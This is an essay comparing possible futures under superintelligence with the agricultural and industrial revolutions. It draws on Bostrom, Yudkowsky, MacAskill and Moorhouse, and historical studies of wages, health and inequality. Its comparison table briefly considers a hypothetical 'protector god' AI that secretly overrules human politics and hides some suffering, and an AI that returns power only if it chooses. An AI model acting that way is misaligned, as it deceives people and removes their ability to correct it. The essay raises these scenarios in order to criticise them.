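Material security is the least controversial condition, because hunger and untreated illness spoil almost any life. It can't give everyone what they want, though. In Bostrom's example, two billionaires each want the longest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. A society could guarantee food, housing, medicine and, for uploads, computing time, and still leave people competing for status. The zoo could also provide material security, which suggests that a good future requires more.

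Consent matters partly because people usually know more than anyone else about what suits them. A superintelligence might know better, but a person could still object that it was her life. However, the AI could also cause her to consent. A story in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's 2024 book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, tests this. A billionaire leaves his fortune to his space heater. The trustees can't find anything a heater wants, so they add an AI to it and keep improving the AI until it is superintelligent. Scott Alexander's review of the book describes the question at the end: what if the heater had asked, early on, to go back to being a heater?

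The superintelligence may be delighted with how things turned out, but its delight is weak evidence that they turned out well, because the trustees made the mind that feels it. The gratitude of an upload, or of an Epsilon in *Brave New World*, is weak evidence for the same reason. Later approval can't replace the prior consent of someone who understood the change and could have refused it without ruining their life.

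Refusing enhancement or uploading could be dangerous. In an essay for The Conversation, Anders Sandberg expects that some people will refuse every enhancement on principle and think of themselves as the real humans. He compares them to the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States makes possible and protects. He thinks that if biological humans die out in the long run, the most likely reason is a lack of tolerance and binding contracts between them and their successors. If a government set everyone's basic income at the small amount an upload needs, people would be free to refuse uploading but would starve if they did.

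The freedom to leave protects the other conditions, because rulers know that people can walk out of a place that fails them. But that freedom may be worth little if it exists only in law. The Hutterites are a Christian group who farm in colonies and own everything in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church. They asked for a share of its property, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that they were entitled to nothing. Anyone born in such a colony may leave at any time, but has to start again with no money, even after a lifetime of work.

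*Brave New World* has an exit too. Mond, the man in charge, sends people who think too independently to islands, where he says they will meet the most interesting men and women in the world. One of them, the writer Helmholtz Watson, asks for an island with a bad climate because he thinks he would write better there. When John asks to go too, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment. Like the doors in Pettit's argument, this exit is open only while Mond allows it.

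### A say in the rules, and a way to change them

In the 1880s George Pullman, who made railway sleeping cars, built a town for his workers near Chicago. It had brick houses with running water, parks, a theatre and a library. His company owned all of it and ran it without asking the residents. The economist Richard Ely visited and called it "benevolent, well-wishing feudalism". When orders collapsed in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter but did not lower the rents. The workers went on strike, and in 1898 the Supreme Court of Illinois ordered the company to sell the houses.

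One reason to give people a say is that rulers need to hear what is going wrong. That reason would be weak under a superintelligence, which could find out without an election. But people also need a say because their rulers may stop wanting the same things as they do. The Pullman company knew that its tenants couldn't pay the rent, but they still needed a say because it no longer wanted what they wanted. Pettit's idea of non-domination concerns this danger, which greater intelligence in a ruler doesn't remove.

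Being able to reverse mistakes matters because people may not notice when they are making one. In an essay from Forethought's *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse point out that slavery and the subjugation of women often didn't look wrong at the time, even to some of the victims. They add that almost every moral outlook finds today's world deeply flawed. A cosmopolitan sees millions of children dying of preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion sees over 70 million abortions a year, and an environmentalist sees ruined ecosystems. These outlooks can't all be right, but the designers of a new society would be unwise to assume they had made no serious moral mistakes of their own.

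Making everything reversible would be dangerous, however, because a majority could remove everyone else's protections. Germany's 1949 constitution guards against this by forbidding amendments that abandon human dignity or democracy, while leaving most other provisions open to change. A charter for living with superintelligence could likewise make a few protections permanent, including the right to amend the rest of the charter.

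Individuals may want to give up their own chance to turn back. Bostrom suggests zones without the rescue technology of his utopia, so that climbing a mountain would carry a real risk of death. Alexander asks what should happen when a climber falls into a crevasse there and shouts that she regrets her choice. Always rescuing climbers would remove the danger, but never rescuing them would mean she dies for a preference she no longer has. Mountaineers already accept a similar risk on the upper slopes of Everest, which helicopters can rarely reach. But they accept it for one climb at a time, which is very different from binding a whole population forever.

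### How do people live when nobody needs their work?

The classic study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed in 1929 and 1930. The psychologist Marie Jahoda, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and their colleague Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village in the winter of 1931–32. They kept a file on each of the 478 families, about three quarters of which lived on unemployment relief. They also collected diaries and life histories, and hid by a window to watch how people walked down the main street.

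The villagers had much more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging. Of 68 men the researchers watched, 39 stopped three or more times on their way down the street, compared with 3 of 32 women. The women still had homes to run and children to feed, and many complained of having too little time.

Poverty explains a lot of this. Jahoda and her colleagues sorted 100 families by mood and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for family size:

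| Mood of the family | Families | Income per adult, in schillings |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16 | 34 |
| Resigned | 48 | 30 |
| In despair | 11 | 25 |
| Apathetic | 25 | 19 |

Apathy may also have made some families poorer, and the researchers had no similar village with a working mill for comparison. Marienthal shows in detail what happens when a community that expects men to have jobs loses its work and income together, but it can't show what would happen to rich people whom nobody expected to work.

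Lotteries come closer to separating the effects of money from those of work, because chance decides who gets the money. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and compared those who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, and the effect showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, $1 million would move a person from the middle of a group of 100 past about 15 others. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

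Most of the lottery winners kept working. Using Swedish tax records, Cesarini, Lindqvist and two other economists (2017) found that yearly earnings fell by only about 1.1% of the prize, or $1,100 for a prize of $100,000. These studies are good evidence that unearned money doesn't generally ruin people. They are much weaker evidence about life without work, because winners could choose to keep their jobs and lived among neighbors who had jobs.

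A German study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) gives more direct evidence of why joblessness hurts. It followed people in a long-running household survey and found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired. Retiring can't have changed their days much, since they had no job before or after, but it did change what other people expected of them. Some of the misery of unemployment seems to come from breaking the social rule that people should work, and that part might disappear if nobody had to. However, retired people can look back on a career, which people born after jobs disappeared would never have.

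### What would be left to do in a solved world?

Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem Bostrom describes. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the jobs, from "deep redundancy", in which effort of any kind is unnecessary. Tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI could write a language directly into their brains, so they would have no practical reason to exercise or study. Even parents' care might become unnecessary. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents might slightly harm a child by caring for it themselves when a perfect substitute was available.

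Bostrom answers with what he calls five rings of defence against futility, each adding something to a life that has only the ones before it:

1. Pleasure, which could be far more intense than anything people feel today.
2. Experiences with rich content, so that the pleasure comes from grasping a beautiful proof or a piece of music.
3. Activities worth doing for their own sake.
4. Artificial purposes, which people adopt in order to have something to strive for. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but only by means of a club.
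5. Purposes that come from other people and from traditions. If your friend wants you to write her wedding speech yourself, no AI can do it for you.

He also expects people to notice what he calls "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which can't be seen until the sun goes down, because pain and injustice rightly take up our attention now.

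Purposes that come from other people seem the strongest of these, because they survive when a machine could do the task better. In Bostrom's simplest example, one person gives another a purpose by caring whether the other does something. But such purposes can become contrived. Alexander imagines someone pledging to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, and finds this gimmicky. He also doubts that sport would last. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, a computer could tell every weightlifter in advance what she would lift next year, and the medal would go to whoever missed the fewest training sessions.

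Hammerton finds a more basic gap. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in a solved world couldn't do. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good shouldn't be enough, and suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for some lost meaning. Hammerton accepts both as possibilities, but points out that Bostrom never says how to weigh one kind of value against another, so readers can't tell whether the pleasure and beauty would be enough to make up for the loss.

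Yudkowsky had worked on the same problem fifteen years earlier, under the name "fun theory". Its central claim is that a good life has many ingredients, including challenge, love, learning and play, so a society that maximized any one of them would lose the rest. *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) advises people designing utopias to picture an ordinary day after the novelty has worn off, to replace drudgery with better challenges instead of removing all difficulty, and to keep a supply of new things to learn. The inhabitants should grow stronger over time and do things with their own hands and brains, or with tools they understand.

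Bostrom's utopians mostly accept that shortcuts exist but choose not to use them. Yudkowsky thinks shortcuts do harm even when unused, because a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way around it. He would therefore keep vastly superior minds out of the challenges humans take on, or change people so that they didn't mind being unnecessary.

Board games offer mixed evidence about how people fare when machines surpass them. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and more people play and watch chess now than did then. But Lee Sedol, who lost a match at the game of Go to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that even the best human would face an entity nobody could defeat. Playing for fun may survive machines better than the ambition to be the best at something, though most people have never had a realistic chance of being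 the best at anything.

In *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009), Yudkowsky explains how help can empty a person's choices of their effect. An AI wants you to have at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have earned almost everything yourself. But if you had been going to earn only $400,000, it would have foreseen that and given you $600,000. Whatever you earn up to a million, the result is

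your earnings + (1,000,000 − your earnings) = 1,000,000

If the AI had given everyone a flat million dollars, you would have had $1,999,750, and every dollar you earned would have made you a dollar richer. That larger gift would have left you more control over how your life turned out.

This counts against the protector god more than against the open dictator, because the god's hidden corrections make people's feeling of control less and less accurate. Yudkowsky would prefer a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and no gods who meddle beyond that. He observes that people pray to gods but don't ask gravity for exceptions. His proposal would give people's choices real consequences, but the original choice of rules would matter enormously, and people would still need a way to change them.

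### What would digital people need?

Most of these conditions apply to digital people too. For an upload, for example, a way out would be the right to move to a computer that someone else owned. The main argument for including digital people is that being in a machine would not make their suffering, if they can suffer, any less bad. They might also far outnumber humans, so a society that treated them badly could be bad overall even if every human in it flourished.

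A harder case is a digital worker whose makers designed her to love serving people. She is happy, doesn't want to leave, and would turn down a salary. Forethought's essay raises the possibility that owning a being who matters morally is wrong even if she enjoys her life and wants to do the work. Someone who objects to how the World State makes Epsilons should probably agree. The cases differ because the Epsilon could have developed normally, while the worker would never have existed with other desires. But that difference would also excuse engineering a human child's preferences, which many people reject.

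Full voting rights could let fast-multiplying digital people outvote humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that anyone who thinks human values are special might count that as losing nearly everything. Some protections don't carry this risk. Pausing a mind and keeping its file harms it much less than deleting it, and lets people restart it if they later decide that it was conscious. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released, for as long as the company exists.

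### Could a pleasant future still lose most of its value?

A future might meet all seven conditions and still be far worse than it could have been, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the essay from the Forethought series. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

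They compare such a future with the best one humanity could realistically achieve, which they define as better than 99.99% of the ways things might go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half of that value, and a "eutopia" at least 90%. A future has less than half the value of the best one if a coin toss between the best one and extinction would be better than getting the lesser future for certain. They aren't recommending the coin toss, since gambling with other people's lives may be wrong whatever the odds.

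The common-sense utopia might fall short in ways its residents would never notice. It might be too small, because a galaxy full of flourishing people could contain billions of times as much wellbeing as one solar system. It might also rest on a mistake about what makes life go well, and no single choice would be safe on every reasonable view. If only conscious feelings count, a world of friendship and scholarship wastes resources that could have supported beings in constant bliss. But a world of blissful beings without friendship or knowledge loses almost everything if those count as well.

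MacAskill and Moorhouse think the value of a future may behave like a product, so that one bad factor spoils the rest. Suppose six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 out of 1. Their average is a respectable 0.78, but multiplied together they give about 0.02. In a simple model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1:

value = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅

The average future then has a value of (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, while one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best that people can achieve, only about 1.5% of futures reach even half that value.

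That result depends heavily on multiplying the five factors. If value is their average instead, the best future in a thousand scores about 0.87, and about 69% of futures get at least half of that. Some factors do seem to multiply. Freedom, for example, is worth little to people in constant agony. Averaging seems to fit others better, since a happy and free society with little diversity is still good in many ways. The factors also probably aren't independent, because a society that is free, rich and able to correct its mistakes is more likely to get several of them right together.

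The measure can also mislead. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value may sound barren but needn't be. Today's world with all its pain removed might score no higher. Someone choosing where to live can reasonably ignore how many other galaxies are inhabited. Scale matters to what humanity should aim for, but much less to whether the people in a given future have good lives.

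According to a *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than picking an ideal and building it. Viatopia is a temporary state from which society can still steer towards something close to the best. He concedes that the strongest argument against his approach is that nobody knows how much people can do to make a surviving civilization flourish. Under his approach, being able to reverse mistakes matters more than any other condition, because a society that keeps this ability can still correct its mistakes about the others.

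### How five futures measure up

The table presents each future roughly as the people who describe it intend, so the AI in the full handover really is benevolent. "Uploading" means a society in which most people have uploaded themselves. Several entries depend on who holds power, including nearly all of those for uploading, because uploading changes what people are made of but doesn't determine who rules or who owns the computers. The zoo and the full handover could both provide excellent material security, but would make it very hard to change course afterwards.

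| Condition | Zoo | Uploading | Protector god | Property-based coexistence | Full handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material security | Good while the keeper's purpose lasts | Cheap to provide, but whoever owns the computers can withdraw it | Partial, because the AI allows some suffering to stay hidden | Good for owners, none for people without property | Probably excellent |
| Consent | None | Real if people can afford to refuse | None, because nobody knows about the AI | To each sale, though not to the system | From those who decide, but not from later generations |
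| Freedom to leave or to refuse uploading | Only if the keeper allows it | People can refuse beforehand, but a destructive scan is final | People can refuse uploading, but can't escape the AI's reach | Yes, for people who can pay for somewhere to live | Only if the AI allows it |
| A say in the rules | None | Depends on who runs the computers and how copies vote | Yes in daily politics, though the AI can secretly overrule it | Yes in human zones, none over the AIs | Only as advice |
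| Chance to reverse mistakes | None for the residents | Backups can repair damage, but nobody gets her old brain back | Good for human mistakes, none for the AI's | Poor, because people who sell their land may never be able to buy it back | None, unless the AI chooses to give power back |
| Something worth doing | Whatever suits the keeper's purpose | Plenty, if real people share the virtual world | Plenty, though effort matters less than people think | Plenty for owners, who can also pay other people for human work | Games, relationships and traditions |
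| Decent treatment of digital people | Unknown | Essential, since most people are digital | Unknown, and there may not be any | Good only if the law lets them own themselves | Depends on the AI's values |

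## How much did farming and industry change human life?

People who expect superintelligence to transform human life usually compare it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, an arc of land in the Middle East, and people in several other regions later developed it independently. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain around 1760. The table gives rough averages for a world of foragers, for the farming world just before industrialization, and for the year 2000.

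| Measure | Before farming | About 1800 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | Perhaps 5 million | 1 billion | 6 billion |
| Energy per person per day, in the most developed regions | 5,000 kcal | 38,000 kcal | 230,000 kcal |
| Yearly income per person, in 1990 dollars | No good estimate | Under $200 | About $6,500 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 to 40 years | 25 to 30 years | About 66 years |
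| People living in a democracy | There were no states | Under 1% | Roughly half |

Luke Muehlhauser collected the figures on income and on life expectancy since antiquity in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* gives the range for foragers. The energy figures come from the historian Ian Morris and include food, fuel and raw materials. A person eats two or three thousand kilocalories a day, so food made up about half of the energy a forager used and around a hundredth of what a person in a rich country used in 2000.

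Farming multiplied the human population by about 200, while industry had multiplied it by six by the year 2000. Energy per person grew by similar factors, 7.6 in the farming period and 6 in the industrial one. Life expectancy barely changed until industry. The two changes differed most in speed, since the first took about 12,000 years and the second took 200. Even domesticating a crop could take thousands of years, so few early farmers can have noticed the revolution. By contrast, a Briton born in 1800 could have travelled by stagecoach as a child and by train in middle age.

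### How did the first farmers live?

The first farmers probably worked harder for their food than foragers did. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) compared the food people get from an hour of work, using data on recent foragers and on farmers with only hand tools. He included the time spent husking and grinding grain, and growing the grain that would be lost in storage or kept as seed. Foragers got 1,662 kilocalories an hour on average and farmers got 1,041. At those rates, a family that eats 8,000 kilocalories a day needs 4.8 hours of foraging or 7.7 hours of farming. After Bowles adjusted for bad harvests and the long wait between planting and eating, farmers got 58% as much food per hour as foragers.

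The true gap may have been wider. The farmers in the data had metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers, and recent foragers mostly live on poor land because farmers took the rich coasts and river valleys long ago. But the forager average comes from a few groups that differ greatly, so Bowles's evidence that farming didn't save labour is stronger than his evidence for how much it added.

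Farming also changed the work people did. At Abu Hureyra, an early farming village in Syria, the anthropologist Theya Molleson found women's skeletons with damaged toes, knees and lower backs, which she attributed to hours of kneeling to grind grain. Children in farming societies generally start work earlier than forager children, according to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*. Among the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom have taken up farming, Mark Dyble and colleagues (2019) found that those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, compared with 20 for those who mainly foraged.

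Skeletons give some idea of early farmers' health, because children who are often hungry or ill tend to grow into shorter adults. Some earlier studies found that the first farmers in western Europe were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them. But height also depends on genes, and the farmers who spread across Europe had different ancestors from the foragers. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) therefore compared the heights indicated by the bones of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted by their DNA. Relative to that prediction, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than foragers.

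This evidence is weaker than it looks. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, and a gap that size would turn up about 12% of the time even if farming had no effect. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming. The genetic score explained just 8% of the differences in height within the sample, so adjusting for it can't have completely removed the influence of genes.

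In Italy and the islands around it, people were getting shorter long before they farmed. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) traced body size there over 30,000 years. Average height fell slowly for most of that time and faster from about 9,000 years ago, before farming arrived about 8,100 years ago. Height was lowest around 6,500 years ago. These dates can be off by centuries because the study fitted a smooth curve to measurements from scattered skeletons, but the decline clearly began before farming.

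Most studies elsewhere also find that height fell when people took up farming, though a few find no change or a small rise. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives two likely reasons for the fall. Farmers ate a narrower range of foods and faced a higher risk of famine, and they caught more infections because they lived close together in permanent settlements. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and found that people there took about 6,000 years to regain the lost growth.

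### Were foragers well off?

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers "the original affluent society". He argued that people can be affluent by producing a lot or by wanting little, and that foragers wanted little and easily got it. His best evidence came from Richard Lee, who had lived with the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari Desert and found that adults spent only about 15 hours a week getting food. The geographer Jared Diamond went further in his 1987 essay on agriculture, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, blaming it for malnutrition, epidemics, tyranny and the oppression of women.

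Critics replied that Lee's figure of 15 hours a week left out most of the work. When Lee later added time spent making tools, cooking and doing other chores, the total exceeded 40 hours. Sahlins's other main example, from northern Australia, relied on observers who had watched two small groups for two weeks or less. Foragers may also have limited their wants to cope with scarcity. Ju/'hoansi adults often told researchers that they were hungry.

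Most forager parents also buried at least one child. The anthropologists Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan (2007) compared recent foraging peoples and found that only about 57% of children reached the age of 15. Those who survived childhood had a fair chance of growing old, and the most common age of death for adults was about 70. Life expectancy was only 30 largely because so many people died as children.

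Diamond's skeletal evidence is also ambiguous. Many early farmers have pitted skulls or defective tooth enamel, which are signs of illness or hunger in childhood. But an illness takes time to mark a bone, so a child who died within a week would have left a clean skeleton, while one who survived would have left a marked one. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues called this the "osteological paradox", and pointed out that a cemetery full of marked skeletons might belong to the healthier population. *Childhood skeletal lesions common in prehistory are present in living forager-farmers* (Anderson, Blackwell and colleagues, 2025) reports such marks in people who still live partly by foraging, and shows that they predict how the immune system works in adulthood. The marks therefore do carry information about health, though it may not be simple to interpret.

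Sahlins was probably right that many foragers had more free time and a more varied diet than the farmers who replaced them. But these advantages fall well short of affluence, and they don't make farming a mistake, because nobody was in a position to compare the two ways of life and choose between them.

### Why did farming spread?

A forager could gain from planting a few seeds even if farming yielded less food per hour than foraging on average. If foraging yields 1,662 kilocalories an hour on average, but only 800 in the last hour of the day, which is spent on the least rewarding plants, then farming for that hour at 1,041 is an improvement. This explains why many foragers farmed a little. As Bowles points out, it doesn't explain why anyone farmed full time, because a full-time farmer must also give up the most rewarding foraging. He told the Santa Fe Institute (2011) that farming was certainly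 not a better technology.

His explanation is that farmers had more children. Forager mothers carry small children from camp to camp, and Ju/'hoansi mothers typically had a baby only about every four years. A mother in a permanent village could have them closer together and wean them on porridge. Suppose a forager woman has 5 children, of whom 42% live to have children of their own, and a farmer has 6.5, of whom only 36% do. The number who carry on each family is then

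5 × 0.42 = 2.1 for the forager and 6.5 × 0.36 = 2.34 for the farmer

The farmer's children are more likely to die, but the farming population still grows about 11% faster each generation. If farmers start as 1% of a region's people, they become half of it after about 42 generations, or a little over a thousand years. Farming can spread this way even if nobody is better off and no forager changes her way of life.

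The archaeology fits this account fairly well. Parkinson and colleagues used 5,263 radiocarbon dates to estimate how many sites people occupied at different times, and found a population boom that started when farming reached Italy and peaked about 600 years later. They also cite genetic studies that estimate population growth increased fivefold after people adopted farming in Europe, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. A model of farming's spread in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* suggests that farmers mostly had children with one another and that few foragers learned to farm from them.

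Bowles adds that farmers had grain and livestock worth stealing, which gave them a reason to invest in weapons. They could also use these weapons to take land from foragers. Farmers had greater numbers too, so a village of tired, badly fed people could still defeat a small band of healthy foragers.

Farmers would soon have been unable to return to foraging. Farming produces much more food per hectare, even when it produces less per hour of work. Once a valley held ten times as many people as foraging could feed, most of them would have starved without their fields. Population growth also meant that better seeds and tools did little for the average farmer in the long run. More food allowed more children to survive, until each person had about as little as before.

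### Did farming make people unequal?

Archaeologists estimate inequality in ancient villages by comparing house sizes. They summarize the differences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all households have the same amount and close to 1 if one household has everything. *The roots of inequality* (2017), a university's summary of research by Tim Kohler and colleagues on 63 sites or groups of sites, reports median coefficients of 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale farmers and 0.35 for larger farming societies.

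In a village with only two sizes of house, the Gini coefficient is the large houses' share of the floor space minus their share of the houses. If a tenth of households have the large houses, a coefficient of 0.17 means they have 27% of the space, and 0.35 means they have 45%. The highest coefficient from the ancient Old World was 0.59. Estimates for wealth in the United States today are above 0.8, but house sizes tend to understate differences in wealth, so the two aren't directly comparable.

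Kohler and colleagues attributed much of the later rise in inequality in Europe and Asia to large animals. A farmer with oxen could plough far more land than one with a hoe, so rich families got richer and some of their neighbours became landless. Mounted warriors later conquered wider territories. The Americas had no oxen or horses, and inequality there levelled off.

Newer work suggests that farming alone didn't have this effect for a very long time. In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (2025), Kerig, Crema and colleagues, including Kohler, compared house sizes across nine regions in the 2,000 years before and after crops became common. Most median Gini coefficients stayed between 0.2 and 0.3. They found a faint upward trend after people began growing crops, but no clear change, even when farmers started using animals to pull ploughs.

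In *The economics of early inequality*, Dow and Reed (2023) describe how inequality could have emerged later in central Europe. The first farmers there could settle almost anywhere. As good land filled up, the families who already held it passed it to their children and kept outsiders away. Eventually some sites were so crowded that rich and poor lived side by side.

Power became concentrated even more slowly. The first states appeared in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago, several thousand years after people in the region had begun to farm. The political scientist James Scott argued in 2017 that grain made these states possible, because it ripens all at once above the ground, where a tax collector can see it. Unlike foragers, farmers couldn't easily leave a bad ruler, because they would lose their food supply. The blog Cold Takes guesses that life got noticeably worse after the rise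 of farming, partly because more people lived under strict hierarchy or in slavery.

### When did British workers start to gain?

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) found that this described Engels' own time quite well. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but real wages rose by only 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew 2.8-fold and real wages 2.5-fold.

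Allen explains the delay through profits. New machines raised the demand for capital, so the yearly return on it rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners saved part of those profits and built more factories, railways and houses. In his account, wages began to keep up with output only once they had built enough. Other historians blame bad luck, including poor harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept bread expensive until 1846. If they are right, British workers might have gained much sooner in a more peaceful half-century.

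The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found a smaller gap between output per worker and wages. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 16% and wages by 12%. Wages then fell further behind for a time, but they had nearly caught up by 1850. Two other recent studies put the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 much higher, at 35% and 46.5%, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

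Crafts also disputes Allen's finding that workers' share of national income fell. They disagree about what to compare wages with. Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week, the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. His employer now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him, so labour takes a larger part of what the business produces. But the weaver spends most of his money on bread and is hardly better off. Something like this happened across Britain as cotton goods became cheap. Crafts calculates that workers' share of income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and that profits grew at the expense of landowners' rents.

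He blames the slow rise in wages mainly on slow progress. Until 1830, output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year. Meanwhile, Britain's population grew by more than 1% a year, faster than earlier economies could have borne without a fall in wages. By 1820, Britain had 35% more people than it would have had at the fastest rate those economies could sustain. He estimates that in earlier centuries, that many extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was a good result.

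### How bad was life in the factory towns?

The historian E. P. Thompson wrote of the Industrial Revolution's "truly catastrophic nature", a description that AIER's *The Great Enrichment Was Enriching from the Start* quotes and disputes. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* describes the optimists' reply that people in 1800 were poor because nobody had industrialized earlier, and that industry cured workers' misery rather than causing it.

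Wages alone can't settle the argument, because people also care how long they live and how hard they work. Hans-Joachim Voth estimated working hours from the records of London's criminal court, where witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing when they saw a crime. He concluded that the English working year grew by about a fifth or more in the late 18th century, to over 3,000 hours, about twice today's average. A family that earned 12% more by working 20% longer was earning less per hour than before.

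The large towns were also deadly. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in the largest English and Scottish towns outside London fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, while the average for England and Wales was around 40. Many labourers moved to such towns anyway because the pay was better than on farms. They may have thought the pay was worth the risk to themselves and to their children, who had no choice about moving.

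Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Herman de Jong tried to combine income, health and working time in one measure of welfare for England. Gallardo-Albarrán wrote in a 2022 LSE post that rising incomes didn't always bring better health or shorter hours. According to AIER, a free-market institute, they found that living standards stagnated or fell slightly in the late 18th century. Between 1800 and 1850, welfare rose by 39% and income per person by 32%. National averages can rise while life in the worst towns gets worse, so the optimists and the pessimists may both be describing real changes.

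The gains were slower still in much of the rest of Europe. DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, finds that in a sample of cities, only Leipzig's workers had clearly higher real wages in 1870 than in 1730. He isn't sure that the Leipzig figures measure the same thing in both centuries.

Parliament slowly passed laws that made factory work less harsh. In 1833 it banned children under nine from most textile mills, and in 1847 it limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Most working men in towns couldn't vote until 1867 at the earliest. Women didn't get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

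### How much better did life eventually get?

To compare the Industrial Revolution with the rest of recorded history, Muehlhauser chose six measures of human wellbeing since 1000 BCE: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to make war, and the share of people living in a democracy. All six were nearly flat for most of that time, then changed sharply soon after 1800. He estimates that life expectancy had varied by perhaps 5 years before industry, and that by 2000 it was about 36 years higher. Even the Black Death, which he thinks killed almost 10% of humanity, left no lasting mark on any of the six measures.

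War-making is the oddest item on Muehlhauser's list. He uses it as a sign of what technology lets people do, since a society that can fly bombs across the world can also fly passengers. It is a poor measure of how well people live, but removing it wouldn't change the result, because the other five curves have the same shape.

The things he couldn't measure matter more. He found no long-run data on happiness, trust or the quality of people's relationships, and he gave up on estimating how many people were enslaved at different times. *The pursuit of well being* warns that some of the evidence historians would need to measure past wellbeing may not exist. Industry could have made people lonelier or less satisfied with what they had without affecting any of the six curves. But parents in 1800 commonly lost two or more children, while most parents today lose none, and that improvement is hard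 to outweigh.

Muehlhauser leaves farming out because there is too little data. His conclusion that no other transition changed human life nearly as much as industry did therefore applies only to recorded history. He also admits that industry may not have caused all the changes that followed it. Much of the gain in life expectancy came from clean water, vaccines and a better understanding of germs. Industrial wealth helped pay for these, but poor countries later adopted many of them without industrializing first.

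### Late gains and the people who paid for them

In both revolutions, people who lived through the early stages gained little, and some lost a good deal. If Macintosh and colleagues are right, farmers in central Europe needed about 240 generations to regain the physical growth their ancestors had lost. British workers waited about two generations for their wages to rise much.

Living standards can rise soon after a country begins to industrialize. South Korea industrialized from the 1960s onward, using machines and medicines that other countries had already developed. Wages rose quickly within a single working life, and life expectancy went from about 55 years in 1960 to 80 in 2010. Britain's long delay may have happened because it industrialized first, or because of the wars and high bread prices that some historians blame.

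People also had little choice about enduring the hardships. The foragers who first planted seeds could stop whenever they liked, but their distant descendants couldn't, because there were too many of them to live by foraging. In Britain, handloom weavers saw their earnings fall by more than half in the early 19th century, and until 1824 the law forbade workers to form unions. Enslaved people in the United States, who grew most of the cotton used in British mills, suffered most. Their number rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860.

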